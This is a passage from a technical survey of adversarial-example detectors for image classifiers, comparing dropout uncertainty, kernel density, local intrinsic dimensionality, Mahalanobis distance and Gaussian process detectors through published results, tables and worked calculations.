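| BIM-B | 60.7% | 4.0% | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.821 | 0.954 | 0.999 |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 91.5% | 0.981 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
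| CW | 98.5% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 92.4% | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.928 |

Detection was easier on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 for every attack except BIM-B. On CIFAR-10, BIM-B raised the uncertainty of only 4% of images. It pushed the rest so far into the wrong class that the network's output changed little when units were dropped, even less than it did for the clean originals. The density measure still detected these images, so the two measures complement each other.

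Low uncertainty is a sign of BIM-B, but high uncertainty is a sign of the other attacks, so a detector trained on one attack may rate another attack's images as less likely to be adversarial than clean images. Lee and colleagues found a case of this when they trained a similar detector on FGSM images and tested it on BIM images from CIFAR-10. Their detector used density and the classifier's highest class probability instead of dropout. Its AUC was 0.16 with a ResNet and 0.03 with a DenseNet, another type of convolutional network, both far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

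Carlini and Wagner re-tested both measures with their own attack, without adapting it to evade the detector. Density still detected the adversarial images on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the adversarial images had a *higher* density than the clean images they came from. In the table, by contrast, CW lowered the density of 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Feinman and colleagues had used the L0 version of the attack, which changes few pixels by a lot, and their perturbations had an average L2 distance of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version, which needed an average of only 0.169 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Density may well detect large changes on CIFAR-10 and miss small ones, but the networks also differed, with accuracies of 82.6% and 91.5% on clean images, so it's hard to be sure that the size of the change is responsible.

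Dropout uncertainty, by contrast, detected CW images better on the harder dataset, which surprised Carlini and Wagner. On MNIST it detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA images, with a false alarm rate below 1%, but only 75% of CW images. On CIFAR-10 it detected 95% of CW images.

A likely explanation is that a CW image on CIFAR-10 only just crosses the boundary of one particular network, and dropout shifts that boundary slightly by switching off random units. Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial CIFAR-10 images needed about four times the distortion to fool a second network as well. MNIST images needed about two and a half times the distortion (5.1, up from 2.05). A minimal CIFAR-10 perturbation is therefore more likely to fail when the network changes, so dropout detects it more often.

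If that is right, the 95% depends on an attack that stops at the boundary, and the BIM-B result suggests that a high-confidence attack would lower it sharply. Carlini and Wagner also give no false alarm rate for the CIFAR-10 figure. The result is still a clear exception to the claim that statistical detectors work only on the simplest images.

### Statistics of the filter outputs

Li and Li use distributions, as the batch tests do, but on one image at a time. A convolutional layer slides K small filters across the image and outputs K numbers at each of n positions. Li and Li treat the outputs at these positions as n draws from a K-dimensional distribution and compute statistics of that sample.

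For each filter, they record the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles of its outputs. They also use PCA directions computed from the layer's outputs for clean images, and for each direction j they take the average absolute coordinate:

sⱼ(x) = (1/n) · Σ |zₚⱼ| / σⱼ

zₚⱼ is the coordinate of position p along direction j, measured from the clean mean, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of that coordinate over clean images. This gives six numbers per filter, or 384 for a layer with 64 filters. The method assumes that a perturbation leaves traces in the filter outputs across much of the image. In the first layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, adversarial images had less extreme outputs than clean ones. Li and Li suggest that the attack works partly by weakening the strong signals in the original image.

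A cascade of classifiers turns these numbers into a verdict. Each convolutional layer has its own classifier, which also receives the statistics from earlier layers. If it judges the image clean, the image leaves the cascade and passes. Otherwise the image goes to the classifier for the next layer. The detector flags only images that every stage has found suspicious, so the rates multiply:

detection rate = t₁ × t₂ × … , false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ × …

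where tᵢ and fᵢ are the shares of adversarial and clean images reaching stage i that the stage sends on. Li and Li set the stages to keep 97% of adversarial images on AlexNet. With five such stages, the cascade would detect 0.97⁵ = 86% of them. If each stage also sent on 60% of the clean images it received, the final false alarm rate would be 0.60⁵ = 8%.

The original experiments used ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 or 227 × 227 pixels. Li and Li chose the L-BFGS attack, an early optimisation method that resembles CW, because it fooled the networks on every image with high confidence. They trained the cascade on 2,000 adversarial and 45,000 clean images and tested it on 2,000 adversarial and 5,000 clean ones. Its accuracy was 83.4% on AlexNet, with an AUC of 0.907, and 90.7% on VGG-16, which has more convolutional layers. A detector that labelled every image clean would be right on 71%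 of that test set, so AUC is more informative than accuracy. The cascade was also tested with artificially evolved patterns, which mean nothing to people but which AlexNet labels confidently. It classified 97.3% of the images in that test correctly, although it had not been trained on such patterns.

Carlini and Wagner re-tested the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the same attack, CW, to generate both the training and test adversarial images. The first stage detected 62% of adversarial images with a false alarm rate of 37% on MNIST, and 56% with a false alarm rate of 40% on CIFAR-10. On equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, those rates give accuracies of 62.5% and 58%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

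Carlini and Wagner also report false alarm rates for the whole cascade, 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, but these are weak evidence about Li and Li's design. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, their cascade rejects an image if *any* stage does, whereas Li and Li's flags an image only if *all* stages do. Under the "any" rule, five independent stages that each flag 37% of clean images would together flag 1 − 0.63⁵ = 90% of them. Under the "all" rule, the same stages would flag under 1% of clean images. But if each stage flags 62% of adversarial images, all five would flag only 0.62⁵ = 9% of them, so the cascade would still have failed at those settings, by missing attacks rather than by raising false alarms.

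A weak first stage doesn't always make the whole detector weak. On AlexNet, the first stage had an accuracy of only 57.5% by itself, but later layers reached 79%. Carlini and Wagner give no separate figures for later stages. They also didn't run their attack on ImageNet, arguing that others had shown ImageNet classifiers to be even easier to attack. The detector thus did well on large photographs against an older attack and poorly on small images against a stronger one, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. We can't tell from these two experiments how much of the drop is due to the attack and how much to the images and networks.

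### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues argue that density can miss an adversarial region. In their example, a clean point and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average distance to those neighbours (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). The two sets of neighbours differ only in how they are spread over near and far distances, which local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures.

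Suppose 10 training images lie within a certain distance of a new image, and 40 lie within twice that distance. On an evenly filled flat surface, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by 2² = 4, and in a solid volume by 2³ = 8. The data around this image therefore look two-dimensional. To avoid choosing two particular radii, Ma and colleagues estimate the dimension from the distances r₁ to rₖ of the k nearest neighbours, in order:

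LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]

If an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing by 4 and taking logarithms gives −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. The average is −0.592, so LID is 1.69. For a second image, with distances of 3.0, 3.4, 3.7 and 4.0, the logarithms are −0.288, −0.163, −0.078 and 0. The average is −0.132, and LID is 7.6. The second image has no very close neighbours but several at nearly the same distance. This is typical of a space with many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume is near its surface. Multiplying all the distances by ten would leave LID unchanged but greatly reduce the density. In the example with equal densities, the clean point has a LID of about 1.53 and the adversarial point 4.36.

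A clean image's neighbours lie on the same low-dimensional surface as the image itself. An adversarial image has left that surface by moving in directions that clean images don't use. Its neighbours probably come from several surfaces, such as those of sevens and threes, and together they span more dimensions than any one surface does. We would therefore expect an adversarial image to have a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

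To build a detector, Ma and colleagues compute one LID value per layer and train a classifier on those values, using clean, noisy and labelled adversarial images. Searching the whole training set for neighbours would be slow, so they search random batches of training images instead, and found that 100 images and k = 20 were enough. Estimates from such small batches are only loosely local. A random batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains only about ten from each class, so about half of the 20 neighbours of even a clean image must come from other classes.

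Ma and colleagues tested five attacks on three datasets. Adversarial images had a significantly higher LID than clean ones, and the LID detector generally outperformed detectors based on density and dropout uncertainty, often by a wide margin. A detector trained on a simple attack could also detect more complex ones. But the researchers ran the attacks with default settings and did not look for the strongest version of each.

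Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, filled two of the gaps with experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the confidence of the adversarial images and tried transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes the images on a different network. LID performed poorly when confidence varied and was ineffective against transfer attacks. The failure against transfer attacks is a serious weakness because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector, or even have a copy of the classifier.

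An extension called multiLID skips the averaging step, which loses information, and gives the classifier all k logarithms as separate features. For example, an image with neighbours at distances 1.5, 1.6, 2.5 and 4 has a LID of 1.69, the same as an image with neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Leaving out the minus signs, the multiLID features are 0.98, 0.92, 0.47 and 0 for the first image, and 1.39, 0.69, 0.29 and 0 for the second. However, the classifier then has k numbers per layer to learn from instead of one, which gives it more opportunity to overfit to a particular attack.

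### Mahalanobis distance

Density and LID both use ordinary distance between lists of features, which treats every feature alike. Lee and colleagues instead measure how unusual a deviation is. They compute the mean μ_c of the features for each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ for the variation of the features around their class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

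d²(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the list of features. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 0.1. An image that is 0.5 from the class mean in the first feature scores (0.5/1)² = 0.25. An image that is 0.5 away in the second scores (0.5/0.1)² = 25. The ordinary distance is the same, but the second image is five standard deviations out.

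The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, with the same shape and orientation for every class. Lee and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form that the last layer of a standard classifier computes. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because other distributions could lead to the same form. As a check, they labelled each test image with the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance. This was about as accurate as the network itself on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

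Two additions improve the score. Before measuring the distance, the detector changes each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, much like an FGSM step with the distance in place of the loss. Lee and colleagues found that this can widen the gap between normal and abnormal images. The detector also computes distances at several layers and adds them up, using weights it learns from labelled examples.

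These additions greatly improve detection, at least for unfamiliar images. When Lee and colleagues showed photographed house numbers from SVHN to a network trained on CIFAR-10, the plain distance at the last layer flagged 54.5% of them at a false alarm rate of 5%. With both additions, it flagged 96.4%. Because the method also flags unfamiliar images that nobody has altered, an alarm does not prove an attack, as with the batch tests.

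For adversarial images, Lee and colleagues compared the full method with LID and with density plus the highest class probability. They trained the detectors on a tenth of the test images and evaluated them on the rest. The first number in each cell of the table is the AUC for a detector trained on the attack it was tested on, and the second is for a detector trained only on FGSM. All results are for a ResNet.

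| Dataset | Measure | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Density and probability | 0.823 / 0.162 | 0.811 / 0.768 | 0.559 / 0.563 |
| | LID | 0.963 / 0.954 | 0.885 / 0.719 | 0.822 / 0.775 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.996 / 0.989 | 0.916 / 0.781 | 0.958 / 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | Density and probability | 0.837 / 0.689 | 0.802 / 0.578 | 0.774 / 0.737 |
| | LID | 0.969 / 0.558 | 0.720 / 0.632 | 0.787 / 0.750 |
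| | Mahalanobis | 0.969 / 0.964 | 0.853 / 0.820 | 0.918 / 0.910 |
| SVHN | Density and probability | 0.662 / 0.432 | 0.897 / 0.843 | 0.766 / 0.679 |
| | LID | 0.907 / 0.849 | 0.924 / 0.673 | 0.882 / 0.766 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.972 / 0.954 | 0.957 / 0.722 | 0.922 / 0.867 |

Mahalanobis distance did best or tied for best in every case except against DeepFool on SVHN after training on FGSM, where density did better. On attacks not used in training, its performance also fell less than LID's in every case, though it still fell sharply against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. DeepFool makes very small changes and stops at the decision boundary, while a single FGSM step is comparatively crude, so a detector trained only on FGSM may have learned to detect much larger deviations.

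Density detected CW images on CIFAR-10 at near-chance levels, consistent with Carlini and Wagner's finding that it fails there. But detection was not always worse on harder datasets. With this ResNet, density did considerably better against CW on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. Mahalanobis distance detected CW images about equally well on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, which contains only digits.

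The paper's introduction lists detection rates of 82.9% for LID and 95.8% for Mahalanobis distance against CW on CIFAR-10, at a false alarm rate of 5%. These seem to be mislabelled AUCs, because the results table lists almost the same numbers, 82.2% and 95.8%, as AUCs. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 95.8% would correspond to a detection rate of about 79% at that false alarm rate. This is still good, but the detector would miss about a fifth of the attacks.

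More recently, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to relax the assumption that all classes have the same covariance. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, they estimate a covariance matrix for each class from a part shared by all classes and a part specific to that class. They also use robust estimators, which leave out images or individual feature values that look contaminated. They compared their method with LID and with Lee and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and the L2 version of CW. For ImageNet they used Diff-PGD, an attack that uses an image-generating diffusion model to make its changes less conspicuous.

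On CIFAR-10, the new method matched or beat the older ones against FGSM and BIM, but on CIFAR-100 it detected CW and DeepFool less well than the 2018 version of Mahalanobis distance did. Zhang and colleagues don't single out LID or ImageNet when they discuss the results, so their discussion gives no basis for ranking the methods on large photographs.

They attribute the losses on CIFAR-100 to unstable estimates of the covariance matrices. The last hidden layer of the ResNet that Lee and colleagues used has 512 features, so its covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, too few to make a separate matrix for each class invertible, as the distance formula requires. A matrix shared across classes can be estimated from all 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues first reduce the number of features with a random projection, and the shared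 part of their matrices also helps, but they still have to estimate the rest of each matrix from a few hundred images of one class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. At least for this method, the number of clean images per class may therefore matter as much as how complicated the images are.

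## How does the Gaussian process detector work, and which attacks does it miss?

Detectors based on density, LID or Mahalanobis distance reduce an image to a few scores, then learn from labelled adversarial images how to weigh those scores. *Adversarial Detection with Gaussian Process Regression-based Detector* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that instead keeps a few hundred labelled examples, half clean and half adversarial, and classifies a new image by its similarity to each one. The team, which is not the one behind the Mahalanobis detector, wanted the detector to learn from very few adversarial examples, because a system in use collects them only when it is attacked. They also wanted to leave attackers no gradient to use.

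### Gaussian process regression

Regression predicts the numerical value at a new input from inputs whose values we already know. Linear regression does this by fitting a straight line. Gaussian process regression assumes only that nearby inputs tend to have similar values.

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables such that any finite number of them follow a joint bell curve. In regression, each variable is the value of an unknown function at one input. The joint bell curve usually has a mean of zero, and a kernel gives the covariance of each pair of values, which is high if the two tend to rise and fall together. The usual choice is the squared exponential kernel:

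k(x, x′) = σ² · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

This has the same form as the Gaussian kernel in the batch tests. The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before the function's values at them are nearly uncorrelated. Before we have any data, the function's value at any input has variance σ².

Suppose we have n inputs with values y. The covariance matrix K has a row and a column for each of them, and the entry in row i and column j is k(xᵢ, xⱼ). For a new input x, let k\* be the list of its covariances with the n known inputs. If we keep only the functions that pass through the known values, the value at x again follows a bell curve, with

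mean(x) = k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ k\*

The mean is a weighted sum of the known values, in which nearby inputs usually count for more. The inverse matrix K⁻¹ keeps near-duplicates from counting twice. The variance starts at σ² and falls by the amount the known inputs explain. Since y doesn't appear in the second formula, the variance depends only on where the known inputs lie, not on their values.

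For a small example, take two known points, one at 0 with the label −1 and one at 2 with the label +1. Let ℓ = 1 and σ² = 1. The covariance of the two known points is exp(−2) = 0.135, so K has ones on its diagonal and 0.135 elsewhere, and K⁻¹y works out as −1.157 for the first point and +1.157 for the second. A new point at 1.5 has a covariance of exp(−1.125) = 0.325 with the first point and exp(−0.125) = 0.882 with the second. The predicted mean is therefore 1.157 × (0.882 − 0.325) = 0.65. The variance is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. The same calculation for other points gives:

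| New point | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The points at 1 and 6 both have a mean of about zero. At 1 the two labels cancel out, while 6 is so far from both labelled points that they give almost no information about it. The variance is higher at 6, which distinguishes the two cases.

Real measurements contain noise. *Gaussian Processes for Regression* (Ebden, 2008) accounts for this by adding the noise variance to the diagonal of K. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean at 2 drops from 1 to 0.91, because the method now treats the label there as inexact.

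We also have to choose ℓ and σ². The standard method picks the values that make the known labels most probable, by maximising

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π

In the noise-free example, this is −2.99 for ℓ = 1 and −4.15 for ℓ = 2. The longer length scale does worse because it implies that the points at 0 and 2 should have similar labels, which they don't. The squared exponential kernel has only two or three such settings to learn, compared with many thousands of weights in a typical neural network. This is the main reason to expect the method to work with small training sets.

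Gaussian processes scale poorly to large datasets. The time needed to invert the matrix K grows with the cube of the number of examples, so doubling the examples makes the inversion take eight times as long. This limits ordinary Gaussian processes to a few thousand data points, according to *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017).

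### A detector trained on 600 images

Lee and colleagues' detector takes as input the probability that the classifier assigns to each class. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes, so the detector receives ten numbers instead of 784 pixel values for an MNIST image or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Lee and colleagues argue that covariance patterns are hard to find in high-dimensional inputs, so a short list of high-level features should suit a Gaussian process better than a raw image.

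Lee and colleagues fitted the regression to the classifier's outputs for 300 clean and 300 adversarial images, using the squared exponential kernel. Their published code trains on one attack at a time, and its sample command specifies 30 examples per class, or 300 over ten classes. For a new image, the detector feeds the classifier's ten probabilities to the regression, whose prediction indicates whether the image is more like the clean examples or the adversarial ones.

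The MNIST classifier was a five-layer convolutional network with 99.3% accuracy on clean digits, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer ResNet with 91.4% accuracy. FGSM and BIM used an ε of 0.4 on MNIST and 9/255 on CIFAR-10. For comparison, Lee and colleagues used the same number of images to train a second detector, a convolutional network that Gong and colleagues had designed to tell clean images from adversarial ones. The table gives the accuracy of both detectors.

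| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | BIM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian process | 92.9% | 69.3% | 97.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| | Neural network | 99.6% | 99.3% | 83.0% | 66.6% | 61.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian process | 76.9% | 50.4% | 94.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| | Neural network | 62.2% | 50.1% | 95.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The Gaussian process detected CW and DeepFool attacks extremely well on both datasets, but did no better than chance against BIM on CIFAR-10.

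Lee and colleagues don't report false alarm rates separately. The neural network's scores of almost exactly 50% suggest that the test sets held equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. If so, an accuracy of 97.9% means the false alarm rate and the share of missed attacks add up to about 4%, and the false alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4%. Where attacks are rare, a rate near 4% would make nearly all alarms false, while a rate near zero could make the detector useful.

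The comparison with the neural network also varies both the method and its input. Gong and colleagues' network works on the image itself, whereas the Gaussian process works on ten numbers from a trained classifier. Learning to detect a faint pattern among 3,072 pixel values from 600 images puts the network at a severe disadvantage. The comparison doesn't include a simpler method, such as logistic regression, applied to the same ten numbers. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the success comes from Gaussian process regression and how much from the choice of input.

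Lee and colleagues also cut the number of adversarial examples from 300 to 200, 100, 50, 30 and 10, with an equal number of clean images each time. They tested FGSM on MNIST and JSMA on CIFAR-10, where the neural network had been the more accurate detector with 300 examples. With fewer examples, the Gaussian process was more accurate, and its accuracy varied less as the training set shrank.

Lee and colleagues chose cases where the detector had lost, which makes this test fairer. But they left out its worst loss, BIM on MNIST, where the neural network led by 30 percentage points. They say in their introduction that the detector beat the network on all the attacks when training data were extremely scarce, but they tested only two combinations of attack and dataset, too few to establish that. They also compared the detector with a method that small training sets hurt unusually badly.

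### Why BIM gets through

The attacks' success rates don't support the claim, emphasised by Lee and colleagues, that their detector does best against powerful attacks, meaning those that usually fool the classifier with small perturbations. BIM and DeepFool fool the classifier about equally often. The classifier still labelled 0.6% of MNIST images and 5.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after BIM, and 0.6% and 6.0% after DeepFool. Yet the detector catches nearly all DeepFool images and is at chance against BIM on CIFAR-10. Perturbation size doesn't fully explain which attacks the detector catches either, since it also catches JSMA, which made the largest perturbations on CIFAR-10.

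A better explanation is that the detector measures how close an image is to the decision boundary, though this is an inference that Lee and colleagues didn't test. They suggest something similar when they write that adversarial images tend to have similar probabilities for two classes and that the detector can learn this. DeepFool, JSMA and CW with κ = 0 stop near the boundary, while BIM usually continues further into the wrong class.

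Suppose a network gives a clean three a probability of 0.99 for "three" and 0.01 for "seven". A CW image made from a seven might get 0.51 and 0.49, and a BIM image 0.999 and 0.001. In output space, the CW image is 0.68 away from the clean three, while the BIM image is only 0.013 away. Under a kernel with any reasonable length scale, the BIM image and the clean three are near-duplicates, so the detector can't distinguish them, however much training data it has.

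The excessive confidence that BIM produces is hard to detect from output probabilities, because they barely change once one class is far ahead in the raw scores. If one class leads another by 10, its probability is 0.99995, and doubling the lead to 20 only brings it to almost exactly 1.

Two other experiments support the explanation. When Bradshaw and colleagues ran CW against ordinary networks, the networks still gave the true label of a typical adversarial image a probability of about 0.49 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.98 for clean CIFAR-10 images. (These are geometric means, calculated from the average log probabilities in their tables.) CW images therefore sit almost exactly on the boundary, at least with the default settings. In Feinman and colleagues' dropout experiment, the version of BIM that continued past the boundary raised the network's uncertainty for most MNIST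 images but very few CIFAR-10 images. The Gaussian process detector also did better against BIM on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

One earlier result fits less well with the idea that CW images lie on the decision boundary. In the experiments with the Mahalanobis detector, a combination of kernel density and the highest class probability barely beat chance against CW on CIFAR-10. Images on the boundary should have been detectable from their highest class probability. Perhaps the attack ran with settings that pushed the images deeper into the wrong class. Whatever the reason, a detector that works against one version of CW may not work against another.

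If the explanation is right, a CW attack with a large κ should evade the detector as BIM does. Kernel density, which uses the last hidden layer, helped to catch the same long-running BIM on CIFAR-10, so the weakness may lie in the ten probabilities that the regression takes as input. Gaussian process regression might do better on features from further inside the network.

### The detector does have a gradient

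An attacker who knows about the detector would want to find a small change to an image that lowers the detector's score. Lee and colleagues argue that their detector can't be used to find this change because its output is non-differentiable. They attribute this to the regression learning a probability distribution from observed data, and conclude that a second attack aimed at the detector doesn't work.

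The formula for the mean contradicts this. After training, K⁻¹y is a fixed list of numbers, which we can call α. The mean is then a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each training example:

mean(x) = Σ αᵢ · k(x, xᵢ)

Its derivative with respect to x is

Σ αᵢ · k(x, xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x) / ℓ²

In the earlier example, with labelled points at 0 and 2, the derivative at 1.5 is 1.07. An attacker at 1.5 can therefore lower the score by moving left, and a step of 0.1 should lower the mean by about 0.11. The actual drop is from 0.65 to 0.53. Rasmussen and Williams point out that the squared exponential kernel is infinitely differentiable, so the score changes smoothly. The final verdict jumps when the score crosses a threshold, but the attacker can use the score itself.

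The detector takes the classifier's probabilities as input, so the attacker also needs to know how those probabilities change with the pixels. Every gradient attack on the classifier already uses this derivative. Multiplying it by the derivative of the detector's score with respect to the probabilities gives each pixel's effect on the score, and standard software does this automatically. Bradshaw and colleagues note that their library passes gradients through every part of a Gaussian process, including the matrix inversion, and they used those gradients to train their networks.

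Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) attacked Gaussian process classifiers this way in *How Wrong Am I?*. They wrote out the derivative and used it to build versions of FGSM and JSMA. These classifiers put the predicted value through an S-shaped function to turn it into a probability, but the kernel and the derivative inside are the same. When the classifier had to tell the digit 1 from the digit 9, the FGSM version with ε = 0.2 cut its accuracy from 99.6% to 51%, about the same as guessing.

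The claim is therefore mathematically wrong. This error doesn't show how easily an attacker could fool both this detector and its image classifier, and Lee and colleagues did not test any attack designed to do so.

### Variance as a warning sign

A detector that compares an image with labelled attacks depends on having the right attacks. A Gaussian process classifier can instead be trained only on clean data, and its variance will be high for any input far from that data. If adversarial images lie off the manifold of clean images, the variance might reveal them without any adversarial examples for training.

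Grosse and colleagues tested this idea on four two-class tasks: telling 3 from 8 and 1 from 9 in MNIST, spotting spam among 4,601 emails, and spotting malicious files among 439,563 PDFs. They took the ranges that contain 95% of the predicted means and variances for clean inputs and rejected anything outside them. The next table gives the share of inputs that this rule rejected. The attacker made the adversarial inputs on an ordinary neural network and tested them on the Gaussian process. The CW attack is the L2 version, except on the PDFs, where it is L0.

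| Task | Clean | JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.4 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 8.9% | 31.3% | 3.7% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Spam | 8.1% | 100% | 5.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Malicious PDFs | 11.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.6% |

Some of the zero rejection rates are harmless, because the rule was applied to every output of an attack, whether or not it fooled the Gaussian process. The CW images of 1 and 9 did not fool it, and hardly any of the altered PDFs did. But the Gaussian process labelled only 54% of the CW images of 3 and 8 correctly, and the rule rejected none of them. When the attacker made CW images of 1 and 9 on a network trained to imitate a Gaussian process model, the Gaussian process labelled 57% correctly, and the rule rejected none of those either.

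In several cells of the table, the rule rejected fewer CW images than clean digits. Grosse and colleagues suggest a link with the squared exponential kernel, which depends only on L2 distance. The L2 version of CW keeps that distance small. They thought a kernel based on another distance might change which attacks succeed, but left that for future work. The same problem with L2 distance defeated the pixel-based batch test.

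The failure on 3 and 8 probably has another cause, because the rule also missed FGSM at ε = 0.4, a change anyone can see. For clean test digits in this task, the average size of the predicted value was about 0.00000001. A Gaussian process predicts almost exactly zero when an input is far from all its training data. This one seems to have treated even clean digits as unfamiliar, so the rule could not tell adversarial digits from clean ones.

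This happens when the length scale ℓ is too short for the data. In the example with points at 0 and 2, changing ℓ from 1 to 0.2 raises the variance at 1.5 from 0.18 to 0.998, although no point has moved. With ℓ = 5, the variance falls below 0.001. The detector would flag nearly everything at ℓ = 0.2 and hardly anything near the known points at ℓ = 5. ℓ is usually chosen to make the known labels as probable as possible, which doesn't guarantee that the variance will be a good alarm.

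Grosse, Smith and Backes (2021), in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, studied the trade-off in tuning the length scale for security on six datasets. Shorter length scales tended to help against one-step attacks such as FGSM, but highly optimised attacks tended to fool them. Longer ones had the opposite strengths. Grosse et al. also prove a more general limit. No adversarial example can fool a classifier that labels an input only if it lies within a small ball around a training example and rejects everything else, provided every input in the ball truly has that example's label. For a Gaussian process to behave like this, every pair of training examples must have zero similarity, which makes K the identity matrix. The process would then have memorised its examples without learning anything that carries over from one to another. A Gaussian process that does generalise may also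 label inputs outside the safe balls.

An attacker can also target the uncertainty directly. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on digits, pictures of clothing and spam that made a Gaussian process classifier give wrong answers with high confidence and low uncertainty.

### A Gaussian process as the last layer

All the digit experiments with variance used raw pixels, and a simple kernel measures the similarity of raw pixels poorly. Bradshaw and colleagues gave the Gaussian process better features by using it as the last layer of a convolutional network and training the two together. On MNIST, the network reduced each image to 100 features. To avoid inverting a matrix with a row for each of the 55,000 training images, the Gaussian process summarised them with 100 representative points.

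Bradshaw and colleagues measured the uncertainty of these hybrid classifiers by the entropy of their class probabilities, −Σ p log p. With ten classes, entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when all ten are equally likely. On MNIST images altered with FGSM to fool an ordinary network, the hybrid's entropy rose towards 2.30 as ε grew, which is how a useful warning signal should behave. When they aimed FGSM at the hybrid itself, its error rate rose much more slowly than the ordinary network's.

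Part of that robustness may come from FGSM being a weak attack. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that when the boundary between classes is strongly curved, a single step can move an image out of the right class without reaching a wrong one. They also ran the CW attack on 1,000 images from each dataset. It always succeeded against the ordinary networks but failed against the hybrid on 381 of the MNIST images and 207 of the CIFAR-10 images. When it did succeed against the hybrid, the average perturbation was larger than for an ordinary network by an L2 distance of 0.26 on MNIST and 0.07 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

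An attack can fail even when adversarial images exist. CW needs raw class scores, which a Gaussian process layer doesn't produce, so Bradshaw and colleagues reconstructed equivalent scores from the probabilities. They used the default settings and warn that tuning might make the attack more effective. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of network were very fragile against FGSM, although the hybrid did somewhat better. They suggest that the more complicated images may form less clearly separated clusters in the features that reach the Gaussian process.

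They give no detection rates or false alarm rates, so their results can't be compared with those of the 2019 detector. They do show that high entropy has causes other than an attack. When they trained networks on MNIST and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the hybrid labelled 28% correctly and the ordinary network 30%. The average log probability of the right label was −2.15 for the hybrid and −4.69 for the ordinary network, compared with −2.30 for a classifier that gives every digit an equal chance. The hybrid's uncertainty was appropriate, but a detector that flags high entropy would have flagged many unaltered photographs.

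## How many labelled adversarial examples does a detector need?

The Gaussian process detector learned from 300 adversarial images, and its designers tried it with as few as 10. Other detectors use tens of thousands, and some use none. These numbers are hard to compare because labelled adversarial images can serve three purposes. The first is to learn the detection rule itself, for instance when a neural network has to find a faint pattern among thousands of pixel values. The second is to set a few numbers in a rule somebody has already designed, such as the threshold for an alarm or a weight for each layer. A few hundred images may be plenty for setting weights. The third is to provide examples of every attack that could come, because a detector may recognise only the attacks it has seen, and even a million FGSM images may not teach it to recognise CW.

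Real adversarial images are scarce because attackers don't label them and the successful ones pass as ordinary inputs. Chen (2019) says in *MetaAdvDet* that training a detector takes tens of thousands of adversarial examples, and argues that new attacks appear faster than anyone can collect that many examples of them.

Defenders therefore make their own adversarial examples by running known attacks on their own images. FGSM needs only one gradient calculation per image, so attacking 50,000 clean images takes little compute. This solves the shortage for published attacks but not for unpublished ones. Chen proposes meta-learning, which trains a system on many small detection tasks so that it can learn to detect a new attack from a few examples.

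### An adversarial copy of the training set

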